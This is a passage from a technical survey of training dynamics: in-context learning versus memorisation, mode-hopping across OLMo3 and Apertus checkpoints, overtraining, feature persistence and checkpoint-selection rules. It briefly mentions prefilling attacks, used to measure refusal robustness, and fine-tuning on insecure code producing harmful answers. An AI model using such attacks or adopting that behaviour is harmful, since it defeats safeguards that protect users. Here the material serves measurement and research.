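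They estimated a network's complexity from how much its loss rose when they perturbed its weights slightly. The complexity of the memorising networks rose with the number of tasks and passed that of the ridge networks at about the point where transience began, as it should if the account is correct. It levelled off above 32 tasks, which they had not expected.

The borrowed formula describes Bayesian inference, not gradient descent. It predicts that networks will always move away from the ridge solution eventually, but those trained on 362 or more tasks never did. Carroll and colleagues say possible reasons include insufficient training and limited capacity. They also note that the trade-off does not explain grokking, where a network moves to a simpler solution without improving its training loss.

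### The general solution as an unfinished memorising one

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue that the general solution is an early approximation to the memorising solution rather than a separate method, and that the network passes through it on the way to memorising.

The one-dimensional example shows how this could happen. The memorising estimate is an S-shaped curve as a function of S. The straight line that best fits this curve on the training data is the ridge estimate, so a network that learns the straight part first will handle new slopes well. When it later learns the bends, it gets better on slopes at or very near +1 and −1, but worse on slopes such as 0.5 if the prompt has more than one example. The curve bends because the training slopes take only two values instead of following a bell curve. If they followed a bell curve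 with the same mean and variance, the best estimate would be the ridge line itself.

Turnbull and Simon worked out the general version for kernel regression, a method with fixed features that learns simple polynomials before complicated ones. The general solution is approximately the terms of the memorising solution up to degree three, where degree is the number of inputs and outputs multiplied together. These terms depend only on the mean and covariance of the training tasks, while higher-degree terms depend on finer statistics such as kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are.

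They then trained networks with a random, fixed first layer on eight tasks. Error on new tasks fell as the networks learned the degree-three part, then rose after about ten million training prompts as they learned higher-degree parts. Only the readout changes during training, so these networks cannot lose a feature. They keep the useful degree-three part but add higher-degree parts to it, much as a slow feature outweighed a fast one in the linear networks of Stern and colleagues. Refitting the readout on new tasks could restore the general solution.

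The next experiment trained 12-layer transformers, whose features do change, on 256 tasks for 300,000 steps without weight decay. One set of tasks was drawn from a normal distribution, which still leaves some kurtosis in a finite sample. Turnbull and Simon adjusted the other two sets to have less kurtosis or almost none. All the networks first approached ridge, the general solution. The network trained on the unadjusted tasks began to memorise first, and the one trained on tasks with less kurtosis began later. The one trained on tasks with almost none kept the general solution until training ended.

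The number of tasks was the same in each case, so it can't explain the difference. Using many tasks may help mainly because a large sample resembles a bell curve more closely. In an extreme case, a network with fixed features generalised almost perfectly from four carefully chosen tasks and still had not memorised them after nearly a billion prompts, although the theory predicts that it eventually would.

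### How to tell the accounts apart

| Account | Weight decay | More training tasks | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit efficiency (Varma and colleagues) | Favours the general solution if there is enough data | Above a threshold, the general solution wins | Moves the network towards the more efficient solution |
| Competition between methods (Singh and colleagues) | Protects the general method if it mainly hinders memorisation | Slow memorisation down | Favours whichever method has the lower final loss |
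| Loss against complexity (Carroll and colleagues) | No direct prediction | Delay the switch | Memorising always wins eventually |
| Early approximation (Turnbull and Simon) | Should hold back the complicated parts | Help by making the tasks look more like a bell curve | Memorising always wins eventually |

The effect of weight decay is poor evidence for choosing between the four accounts, because three of them can explain why a weight penalty preserved in-context learning in the 2023 character experiment. In kernel regression, too, a penalty suppresses the high-degree parts first. The accounts do differ on what happens without weight decay. Turnbull and Simon still predict an early general solution followed by memorisation, and their transformers behaved that way. Circuit efficiency can explain this only with some additional preference for small weights.

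Varying the kurtosis while holding the number of tasks fixed is more informative, and the result favours the early-approximation account for regression. The efficiency and complexity accounts could also explain the result if tasks with low kurtosis were harder to memorise. One could test this by training networks until they memorise each set of tasks, then comparing the size of their weights and their estimated complexity.

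Much longer runs with 362 or more tasks would test the two accounts in which networks always end up memorising. If those networks never moved away from the ridge solution, even with ample capacity, both accounts would leave out something about gradient descent.

The most useful test of forgetting would compare a checkpoint from the peak of in-context learning with the last one. One could freeze the early layers of each, retrain the later layers on new tasks, and see which recovers the general solution more easily. Under early approximation, the last checkpoint should do about as well as the peak one. In the character task it probably would not, because the first layer had stopped linking each label to its character. The general solution may be an unfinished version of the memorising one in regression but a separate mechanism in the character task. If so, only the network trained on the character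 task has lost something that retraining the later layers could not restore.

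## Checkpoints from language-model pretraining

Pretraining a language model means training a transformer to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, over billions or trillions of tokens of text. The developer then usually fine-tunes the model to follow instructions or solve problems. Loss falls smoothly during pretraining, but the last checkpoint may not be the best one to fine-tune. A model's preference for a general method over a shortcut can reverse repeatedly late in pretraining, and a model that has trained for longer can be worse after fine-tuning even if it was better before.

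### Tests that set a pattern against a task

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tracks two families of models whose developers publish intermediate checkpoints and training data: OLMo3, with 7 or 32 billion weights, and Apertus, with 8 or 70 billion. These models trained on 9 to 90 times as much text as a common rule recommends for their size, so they were not undertrained. The paper uses only checkpoints from the main stage of pretraining, in which the text comes in random order from one source, so the task stays the same throughout.

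They wrote six tests in which a shallow pattern suggests one answer and the real task requires another:

| Test | Answer the pattern suggests | Answer the task requires |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | "Positive" for a happy film review | "Negative", because the examples in the prompt reverse the labels |
| Repeated answers | 83, the answer to every example equation | The solution of the new equation |
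| Successive answers | The next number in the sequence 1, 2, 3 | The solution of the new sum |
| Surprising facts | A day on Mercury is shorter than its year | It is longer |
| Trick questions | The ball costs 10 cents | It costs 5 cents |
| Hidden identity | No connection between separate biographical facts | The person they describe, and further facts about that person |

In the arithmetic version of the successive-answer test, the prompt contains 32 solved arithmetic problems whose answers run from 1 to 32. If the next problem is 68 − 62, a model that does the subtraction answers 6, and one that continues the sequence answers 33. OLMo3-32B scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

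The model recovered within 20 billion tokens, less than 1% of the text it had already trained on. It could probably still subtract at the middle checkpoint but gave more weight to the sequence, since it is unlikely to have relearned subtraction from scratch in that time. By contrast, the in-context learning in small transformers faded and did not return.

A moderate shift, rather than a complete breakdown, could produce an accuracy of exactly 0%, because every question includes a sequence that favors the wrong answer. Suppose that subtraction adds 5 points to the correct answer's score, and the sequence adds 4.5 points to the wrong answer's score. The model then gets every question right. If the sequence's contribution rises to 5.5 points, the model gets every question wrong, although it subtracts as well as before.

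These scores measure only reliance. Fitting a probe for the correct answer at all three checkpoints would show whether the answer was still decodable at 2.19 trillion tokens.

Other tests showed similar swings. After 2 trillion tokens, OLMo3-32B identified Hitler from a list of innocuous biographical facts about 90% of the time. But its accuracy on follow-up questions, such as the name of his doctor, varied between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. That test has only five questions per person, each sampled 200 times, so a changed answer to one question can move the score by 20 points. The arithmetic test has 494 questions, so it gives firmer evidence.

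The smaller OLMo3 model was steadier on some tests because it rarely did the task. When the examples in a letter-counting test all had the same answer, its score stayed near 0% throughout pretraining. The Apertus models also switched back and forth between following patterns and doing the task.

Fine-tuning showed the same instability. Earlier research had found that training a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. When Wen and colleagues repeated this training from different OLMo3 checkpoints, some of the models became more likely to choose harmful answers and others slightly less likely.

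### Noise, metrics and the optimiser

Wen and colleagues call these reversals mode-hopping, and they tested three more ordinary explanations.

Accuracy was stable across checkpoints on ten common datasets covering sentiment, topics, mathematics and general knowledge, whereas general noise in the evaluations would have affected those tests too. The stable accuracy also rules out a general loss of ability. The six tests may still be highly sensitive, as they were designed to be, because the ten datasets don't make a model choose between two plausible methods.

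Accuracy could exaggerate small changes, since it drops sharply when the correct answer's probability falls just below its rival's. But the swings remained when Wen and colleagues plotted the difference between the two probabilities, so they must reflect more than tiny shifts around a tie.

They also tested whether the optimiser was bouncing between nearby solutions by loading an OLMo3-32B checkpoint with its optimiser state and training it for one more step at various batch sizes and learning rates. The answer probabilities hardly changed. This rules out a flip caused by one unlucky step, but the arithmetic reversal could have taken up to 20 billion tokens. At 8 million tokens a step, for example, that would be 2,500 steps, enough for a slow oscillation that a one-step test would miss.

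Averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints is a better test of such an oscillation, because movements in opposite directions would cancel. The averaging reduced the swings but did not remove them. Back-and-forth movement in the weights may therefore explain part of the effect, but probably not all of it.

### Competition for capacity

Wen and colleagues favor the explanation that general circuits compete for the model's limited capacity with shallow circuits learned early in pretraining, and that the text in each stretch of training determines which circuits win.

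The researchers' best evidence comes from controlling the training text. They selected parts of the original pretraining data according to whether OLMo3-32B's arithmetic score had improved or worsened when it trained on them, then continued training an intermediate checkpoint on one kind or the other. The model settled on subtraction or on the sequence, as intended, whereas with randomly chosen text it kept switching between the two.

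The experiment shows that data can control which method the model uses, at least for one test and one starting checkpoint. It doesn't show that limited capacity is the reason, because a model with ample room for both methods could also come to rely on the one its recent data favoured. If the two circuits compete for capacity, strengthening one should also weaken the other inside the network, but behavioural tests can't check this.

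The comparison between model sizes is also ambiguous. Larger models used the general method more often after the same number of tokens, as the capacity account predicts. But they had no advantage when Wen and colleagues compared models at equal training compute, where the larger models had seen less text. Size and the amount of training therefore both seem to matter.

Scores on different tests mostly changed separately across checkpoints, although the word "mode" suggests that the whole model switches at once. Scores on two sets of film reviews with flipped labels had a correlation of only 0.43, and the correlation between sentiment and topic tests was close to zero. Scores on paraphrased versions of the same reviews were closely correlated. If circuits do compete, they seem to do so task by task, although scores on different datasets were more closely related in larger models.

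The simplicity of a model's representations was no better as a general predictor of performance. Wen and colleagues calculated several measures of how complex a model's activations and gradients were, then found the layer where each measure best predicted performance on their tests. The average correlations were between 0.35 and 0.56, but even a random measure reached 0.4 when its best layer was chosen. Checkpoints that did well could have either simple or complex representations.

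### The 4.5-trillion-token checkpoint

If a model's preference for general methods changes during pretraining, the last checkpoint may not be the best one to fine-tune. Wen and colleagues tested this with two OLMo3-32B checkpoints, taken after 4.5 trillion and 4.9 trillion tokens.

They fine-tuned both on mathematics and tested them on GPQA, a science test where random guessing would score 25%. The earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% and the later one 29.8%. They also fine-tuned both on 49,000 general examples and 1,000 safety examples, then tried prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the opening words of a harmful answer and the model must stop and refuse. The earlier checkpoint scored 53% for robustness and the later one 21%.

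Wen and colleagues chose these checkpoints because one scored consistently high on their tests and the other consistently low. They made the choice without using the results on GPQA or the attacks, so the comparison is a fair trial of whether the tests predict those results. But with only two checkpoints, the one predicted to do better would come out ahead by chance half the time on each measure, and a quarter of the time on both if the measures were unrelated.

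They then sampled more checkpoints around the pair, along with the final checkpoints from pretraining and from mid-training, a later stage on different data. The 4.5-trillion-token checkpoint was still the best on both measures. Further training improved performance on the kind of task used for fine-tuning, but not on GPQA or against the attacks.

This makes luck a less likely explanation, but all the checkpoints come from one run of one model. The 6.5-point GPQA gap is also fairly small, equal to about 29 questions on the full 448-question test or 13 on its hardest subset of 198. The gap in robustness is more striking. Because the pair came from opposite ends of the scale, the comparison overstates what someone would gain by replacing a typical late checkpoint with a good one.

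Mode-hopping can make a checkpoint worse than both its neighbours, so this result is a reason to test checkpoints rather than to adopt a rule of stopping early, at 4.5 trillion tokens. There is also a separate reason why a later checkpoint might do worse after fine-tuning.

### Longer pretraining, worse fine-tuning

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an earlier model with about a billion weights, to follow instructions. They tuned the learning rate separately for each checkpoint and averaged the results over three fine-tuning runs.

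The model kept improving as pretraining continued, but after fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It did up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% worse on ARC, a set of science questions. Its performance fell to the level of a fine-tuned version pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this decline from extra pretraining catastrophic overtraining.

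The effect depended on the task and the model. When the researchers fine-tuned OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving its answers but worsened its results on some tests of general ability. They found no catastrophic overtraining in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

The larger model may not have trained for long enough to show the decline. Three trillion tokens is about 3,000 per weight for the smaller model but about 430 for the larger one. If the decline depends on the number of tokens per weight, it would begin at about 17.5 trillion tokens in the larger model, compared with about 2.5 trillion in the smaller one. Springer and colleagues leave open whether it would appear there.

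Checkpoints from a single run also differ in their learning rate, which usually falls as pretraining proceeds. To remove this difference, the researchers pretrained small models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. They then fine-tuned the models on new tasks and measured how well the models still predicted ordinary web text.

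For any given fine-tuning learning rate, longer pretraining led to more damage. Random noise added to the weights also did more damage after longer pretraining, so the effect did not depend on anything specific to the new tasks. Springer and colleagues call this progressive sensitivity. At first, the benefits of longer pretraining outweighed the extra damage, but when the changes to the weights were large enough, the extra damage eventually exceeded the benefits.

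A smaller learning rate limits the damage but can also prevent the model from learning the new task. Springer and colleagues chose the rate that worked best on each of six new tasks. Very long pretraining still made prediction of web text worse for four of the six tasks, and performance on the new task itself eventually declined for two of the six.

### A feature that is fragile but not lost

Springer and colleagues analyse a two-layer linear network in which this can happen without the loss of any feature. During pretraining, the network learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but it also gives the network larger weights, which amplify any noise added to the other layer. This raises the expected loss under noise by 2dγ²σ, where d is the number of inputs and γ is the size of the noise.

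A new feature therefore makes the disturbed network worse if σ is less than 2dγ². Suppose that 2dγ² is 0.5 and that the features have strengths of 2, 1, 0.4 and 0.1. Leaving out a constant that is the same in every row, the losses are:

| Features learned | Loss before noise | Loss after noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.17 | 5.17 |
| 1 | 1.17 | 2.17 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.71 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.75 |

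The undisturbed network improves down the whole table and has all four features at the end. But when it is disturbed, the network does best with only two features, because the last two harm it more by increasing its sensitivity than they help by improving its accuracy. With less noise, learning more of them would help.

Springer and colleagues prove a similar result for fine-tuning, which changes the weights in a more structured way. If the new task differs enough from the old one, further pretraining eventually makes the fine-tuned network worse at the old task. Penalising large departures from the pretrained network delays this, but makes the network somewhat worse at the new task.

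Probes fitted before fine-tuning can show whether a model has lost a feature during pretraining. If the feature is intact at that point, but fine-tuning damages it more than it damages the same feature in an earlier checkpoint, the extra pretraining has made it fragile. OLMo-1B's scores before fine-tuning rise with more pretraining, which suggests fragility rather than loss, at least for the abilities that Springer and colleagues tested.

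### Learning-rate decay and sharpness

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the fragility to the falling learning rate. They explain the link by sharpness, which is how steeply the loss curves upwards when the weights move in the worst direction.

Suppose the loss in one dimension is ½sx², where s is the sharpness and x is the distance from the minimum. The gradient is sx, so a step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηs. If s is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. In many networks trained by gradient descent, sharpness rises to about this limit and then hovers there. Reducing the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises the limit from 2,000 to 20,000. Language models use optimisers that rescale their steps, so the formula is only a rough guide for them.

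Calculating the sharpness of large models directly was impractical, so Rofin and colleagues instead added noise to the weights and measured how much the predictions changed. Sharpness measured this way rose during the pretraining of all five models they examined. Two of these, SmolLM3 (3 billion weights) and Apertus (8 billion), trained at a learning rate that stayed constant until near the end, then fell. Their sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose steeply when it fell. In SmolLM3, the damage from fine-tuning also began to increase steeply at that point.

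They explain the damage by comparing how much one fine-tuning step lowers the loss with how far it moves the representation. The movement grows roughly in proportion to the step size, but the reduction in loss has diminishing returns. For example, if a step of size α lowers the loss by α − α²/2, a step of 0.5 lowers it by 0.375 and a step of 1 by only 0.5. For each unit of improvement, the larger step moves the representation by 2 units and the smaller step by 1.33. A sharper starting point makes the returns diminish faster, so it has much the same effect as a larger learning rate.

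Experiments on four models with a billion weights each support this. Among versions that reached the same loss on the fine-tuning data, those trained with higher learning rates did worse on six tests of general ability. Their representations had also rotated further from the original ones. A rotation can cause readout misalignment without erasing anything, so this measure doesn't show that the models lost features.

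Noise sensitivity is also close to what Springer and colleagues had already measured, so finding that it accompanies forgetting partly restates their result. Only the timing is new evidence, and it is not conclusive because developers often change the data mixture when they lower the learning rate. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established a causal link between decay and sharpness, and that they worked mostly with small models.

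In the controlled runs of Springer and colleagues, longer training produced more fragile models even though the learning rate decayed to zero in every run. Decay could still be responsible if a longer run spends more steps at low rates and has more time to sharpen. Otherwise, the amount of training must matter in its own right. Pretraining at a constant rate for different lengths of time, then fine-tuning without any decay, would help to separate these explanations.

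### Equal scores and unequal durability

A skill's fragility also depends on when the model first trains on data for it. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on web text, trained them on a target domain such as music, and then fine-tuned them on something else, such as chemistry. Most of their models had 135 million weights, and they repeated the main comparison at one billion weights.

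One experiment varied how much of the music data was mixed into pretraining, from none to all of it. In the second stage, every model trained on the music data until it stopped improving. All the models then predicted music text about equally well, so a validation score taken at that point would not have distinguished them. But after fine-tuning on chemistry, the models that had seen more music data during pretraining remained better at predicting music text.

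The models that started on music early had also seen more music data in total, so Feng and colleagues ran a second version of the experiment in which every model saw the music data once. Moving more of that data into pretraining made the models worse at music after the second stage but better at it after fine-tuning on chemistry. The best way to split the music data between the two stages therefore depends on whether anyone will train the model further.

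Their theory uses a linear network like that of Springer and colleagues. Some features matter only for music, while web text and chemistry share others. Without early exposure to music, the network never develops the music features, and later training can't create them because a feature with zero strength receives no gradient. The network can then improve on music only by altering the shared features, which fine-tuning on chemistry changes again. A network with separate music features keeps them during this fine-tuning because chemistry text doesn't activate them, so they receive no gradient.

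The zero-gradient step is exact only in this idealised network, since a real model's features rarely start at exactly zero. But the theory explains how two checkpoints with the same score can differ in how long the skill lasts. Feng and colleagues measured loss and did not test reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much early exposure protects a model's answers in practice.

### Internal features across pretraining

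Several groups have used crosscoders to study whether features disappear during pretraining. A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary of features, like the one Fel and colleagues used, but fitted to several checkpoints at once. Each feature has a separate vector at every checkpoint, and a shrinking vector suggests that the feature is fading.

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 32 snapshots of Pythia, a family of research models, at two sizes. Features that existed in the random starting weights gradually decayed. Most others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, when the directions of many features also changed almost completely. To check their measure, they fitted linear probes at each snapshot. Probe error was lower for features with longer vectors, with an average correlation of −0.87, so a shorter vector usually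 did mean that a feature was less decodable.

Most of the newly formed features were present in more than 60% of the snapshots. This is stronger evidence of persistence than it sounds, because 11 of the 32 snapshots come from before step 1,000. A feature that formed at step 1,000 could appear in at most 21 snapshots, and it had to appear in at least 20 to pass 60%. However, a feature counted as present whenever its vector was longer than a fixed threshold, so it could fade considerably and still be counted.

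In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) found much more turnover in two small Pythia models. They fitted a separate dictionary at each of seven checkpoints and matched features across checkpoints if they responded to the same text. In the smaller model, 43% of the features whose responses were most widely spread at step 1,000 (the top quarter) survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of those in the bottom quarter.

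Matching errors probably account for some of these disappearances, since dictionaries fitted separately can divide the same activations into different features. To count as surviving from step 1,000, a feature had to be matched successfully five times in a row. If each match had an 80% chance of finding a feature that was still there, only about a third of permanent features would appear to survive. A crosscoder avoids this problem by fitting all the checkpoints together.

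In both studies, most of the change comes early. Stecher and colleagues found that the rate at which new features appeared fell about fortyfold in the first 1% of training. They also identified about 50 long-lasting features in each model, most of which existed by step 1,000. Removing these long-lasting features raised the loss by 0.90 in the smaller model and 0.52 in the larger one. Removing a similar number of broad but less persistent features raised it by 0.57 and 0.14, respectively. The uncertainty ranges overlap for the smaller model, but the difference was clearer in the larger one.

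A feature can persist while its importance changes. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) estimated how much each feature helped models choose the right verb form, as in "the keys are". Pythia-1B reached over 90% accuracy after 4 billion tokens and stayed level until training ended at 286 billion. Over that period, the model came to rely less on features for particular words or word endings and more on features for grammatical categories, a change that its accuracy did not show.

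For this task, the model stopped relying on a feature that detects "man" and later relied on it again, much as OLMo3-32B returned to subtraction. Of the feature's total estimated effect across three checkpoints, 52% came at 1 billion tokens, 1% at 4 billion and 46% at 286 billion. Such cases were uncommon. Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients instead of removing each feature.

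A checkpoint can also contain a feature that its readout does not yet use. In *Learning to Read Out*, an early Pythia-1B checkpoint continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". When the researchers passed the same activations through the final checkpoint's readout, "are" scored higher. The readout reorganised mainly between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, when probes could already decode whether the subject was singular or plural. In small models trained from scratch, a higher learning rate for the readout alone shortened this delay.

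Swapping readouts in the same way could help explain the arithmetic reversal in OLMo3-32B. If the readout from 2.17 trillion tokens restored the correct answers at 2.19 trillion, the change would lie in the last layer; otherwise, the earlier layers would need checking. The existing crosscoder studies would probably miss such a reversal, because Ge and colleagues' later snapshots are about 28 billion tokens apart. OLMo3-32B's score fell over 20 billion tokens and recovered over the next 20 billion.

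## Tests of checkpoint selection rules

The swings in OLMo3-32B's arithmetic score matter to a user only if some practical test shows which checkpoints to avoid. Most users either follow one of five selection rules or average the weights of several checkpoints.

| Rule | Information needed | Losses it can detect | Losses it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint | None | None | All |
| Lowest validation loss | Labelled held-out data from the training source | Those that make in-distribution predictions worse | Those that another feature makes up for |
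| Highest validation accuracy | The same | Those that change in-distribution answers | The same, and fading that has not yet changed any answers |
| Highest worst-group accuracy | Held-out data with labels and group labels | A shift towards a known spurious feature | A shift towards a spurious feature that nobody has labelled |
| Highest accuracy on shifted data | Labelled data from another source | Those that matter under that shift | Those that matter only under other shifts |
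| Averaged weights | Two or more checkpoints from one run | None, though averaging may soften a loss | All |

Validation loss, for example, would reveal feature unlearning in Montanari and Urbani's network but not in that of Imai and colleagues.

All of these scores also depend on the network's trained last layer, so a user with a small balanced dataset should try refitting that layer before rejecting a late checkpoint.

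### Early stopping

Early stopping means ending a run once the validation score has failed to improve for a set time. Lutz Prechelt compared automatic criteria for early stopping in 1998. The method saves computation, but it relies on the assumption that a score that has stopped improving will not start again. In Power and colleagues' division task, the held-out loss rose for almost 100,000 steps before the network learned the rule. Choosing a checkpoint after the run has finished takes more computation but keeps the later checkpoints available.

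A language model's validation loss can rise while the model gets better at its task. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for 50 epochs to act in two text-based worlds, one about household chores and one about school science. They trained it only on an easier group of tasks, then tested it on new examples of those tasks and on harder types left out of training, such as heating an object. Validation loss typically reached its minimum within the first few epochs, but success on both groups often kept rising long after that and was sometimes highest near epoch 50.

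These results are preliminary and come from one model. Some late checkpoints did much worse than the ones just before and after them. The harder household group has only 61 test tasks, so each score has a standard error of about 6 points and some of the jumps may be noise.

*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) helps explain how a model's accuracy can improve while its validation loss gets worse. It reports on an ordinary language model with a billion weights, trained for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens. After validation loss began to rise, the model kept improving on multiple-choice tests because the gap in loss between right and wrong answers kept widening. For example, if the loss on the right answer rises from 2.0 to 2.4 while the loss on the wrong one rises from 2.5 to 3.5, the model assigns the right answer a lower probability than before, but the gap grows from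 0.5 to 1.1.

Rising loss is not always harmless, though. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, fine-tuned the same size of Llama model on worked maths solutions for ten epochs. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and a variant called PiSSA. They then compared the checkpoints that different rules would choose:

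| Method and rule | Epoch chosen | Accuracy on familiar tests | Accuracy on shifted tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, lowest validation loss | 2 | 51.7% | 70.6% |
| LoRA, highest validation accuracy | 9 | 53.0% | 67.9% |
| LoRA, best on shifted tests | 1 | 51.3% | 71.3% |
| PiSSA, lowest validation loss | 2 | 48.5% | 65.5% |
| PiSSA, highest validation accuracy | 10 | 51.4% | 65.5% |
| PiSSA, best on shifted tests | 1 | 48.6% | 68.0% |

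With LoRA, the later checkpoint was better on familiar tests and worse on shifted ones. With PiSSA, the checkpoints chosen by the two validation rules did equally well on shifted tests, and both did worse than the checkpoint from the first epoch. Ruan, Chen and colleagues recommend training for only one to four epochs and keeping the last checkpoint, or choosing the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy among those whose validation loss is still acceptable.

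Validation loss rose in both studies, but more training improved performance on unfamiliar tasks in one and worsened it in the other. A user can find out whether more training is helping or hurting that performance only by testing on unfamiliar tasks.

Models with nearly equal validation losses can also differ widely in general skills. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned a model on customer-support data for eight epochs, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one. The validation losses were 0.13 and 0.14, but the scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, were 0.15 and 0.39. The run with the slightly better loss had therefore lost far more of its ability to follow instructions. This is only one comparison, but it suggests caution about mid-run checkpoints, because they are usually saved while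 the learning rate is still high. For the same reason, a checkpoint from epoch 3 of a ten-epoch run is not equivalent to the final checkpoint of a three-epoch run.

### The best of 20 equal checkpoints

Trying many checkpoints and keeping the best one can produce an apparent gain when there is nothing to gain. Suppose that a run has 20 checkpoints, that each would answer 70% of all possible questions correctly, and that a user scores them on 500 questions. The standard error of each score is

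√(0.7 × 0.3/500) = 0.0205

or about 2 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of 20 scores lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The best checkpoint therefore appears to score about 73.8%, nearly 4 points too high. On new questions it will score 70%, like the rest.

Checkpoints from one run tend to get the same questions wrong, which reduces the apparent gain from picking the highest-scoring one. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, that gain is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if the scores were independent.

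| Checkpoints compared | Apparent gain, independent errors | Apparent gain, correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 points | 1.1 points |
| 20 | 3.8 points | 1.7 points |
| 100 | 5.1 points | 2.3 points |

Picking the checkpoint with the best score overstates accuracy more when the group is small. With 180 examples, the number of blond men in the CelebA test set, the standard error is 3.4 points, and the best of 20 independent scores would be 6.4 points too high on average. Worst-group accuracy is the right measure to track when the spurious feature is known, but it is often the noisiest.

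Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used 75 real fine-tuning runs to measure how much of the apparent gain from choosing the most accurate checkpoint is luck. They split the test questions in half, found the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better on the half used to choose it but only 0.05 points better on the other, so almost all of the gain was luck.

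### Selection compared with the last checkpoint

The same team compared selection rules on finished runs, so they could apply every rule to the same checkpoints. The models had between 1.7 and 14 billion weights, and the runs lasted up to 756 steps and had 10 to 31 checkpoints each. In a typical run, the best and worst checkpoints differed by 3.5 points.

One rule selected the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. A second selected the checkpoint whose written answers to the validation questions were most accurate. A third, which needed no labels, found the most common answer to each question across all the checkpoints and selected the checkpoint that agreed with these answers most often. The table gives the accuracy of each rule's selected checkpoint on separate test questions minus that of the last checkpoint, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

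| Rule | Maths, 60 runs | Common sense, 12 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest validation loss | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) |
| Most accurate answers | +0.01 (−0.33 to +0.35) | +0.09 (−0.06 to +0.22) |
| Most agreement | +0.15 (−0.08 to +0.37) | +0.12 (−0.03 to +0.28) |

Selecting by validation loss did worse than using the last checkpoint. Both rules based on written answers clearly beat selection by validation loss, by 0.7 to 1.1 points, but neither clearly beat the last checkpoint. Chang and colleagues correctly call that last comparison unresolved, but given the intervals, the average gain over the last checkpoint across runs like these is unlikely to be more than about 0.4 points.

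Selecting checkpoints by accuracy gave results 0.32 points better when the validation set grew from 32 maths examples to just over 300, but this only brought it level with using the last checkpoint. A further comparison used 12 existing runs and 1,024 maths questions for validation. The intervals were too wide to separate any of the rules, including validation loss, from the last checkpoint.

The runs were short and the test questions resembled the training data, so losing a feature late in training had little chance to affect the results. The agreement rule is also weak when a model loses a feature early in a run, because most of the checkpoints will then lack it and the most common answers will come from the damaged checkpoints.

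### When the test data come from somewhere else

Selection is harder when the model will face data from a source that the user cannot sample. Researchers in domain generalisation study this problem by training on several sources, or domains, and testing on another. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, pointed out that papers in the field used different selection methods without making the difference clear. They set out three:

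- **Training-domain validation** pools held-out examples from all the training domains. It assumes that the test data will be similar.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** trains one model per training domain, leaving that domain out each time, and averages the models' accuracies on the domains they did not see.
- **Oracle selection** uses validation data from the test domain itself.

The oracle was limited to 20 queries per training method, one for each choice of settings, so it could not search through the checkpoints of each run. Under these shared rules, many specialised methods did not consistently outperform ERM.

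Later papers explain why each option is unsatisfactory. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that checkpoints with high validation accuracy often did badly on the test domain, and attributes this to spurious correlations in the validation set. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with coloured digits, an extreme case, the round with the lowest training accuracy did by far the best on shifted data.

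Leaving domains out takes a lot of compute, and with only two training domains it halves the training data. *OoD-Bench* (2021) instead validates on a source that matches neither the training nor the test data. This is the most realistic version of a shifted test, since the developer of a medical system, for example, may well have data from a second hospital but not from the one that will buy the system.

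*Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that oracle selection favours methods with many settings, because they have more ways to fit the test data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) extends the objection to worst-group accuracy. If a method is supposed to work without group labels, using them to choose its checkpoint gives it information it shouldn't have.

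### How much an oracle could gain

Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, measured how much performance drops without an oracle. Their networks identify activities such as walking or climbing stairs from three seconds of a phone's motion data. Napoli and Borin tested two kinds of shift. In the cross-dataset shift, they left out one of six datasets, so the people, phones, recording methods and sometimes the phone's position changed together. In the cross-position shift, they left out one of four positions on the body, such as the shin, and kept the people, phone and recording method the same.

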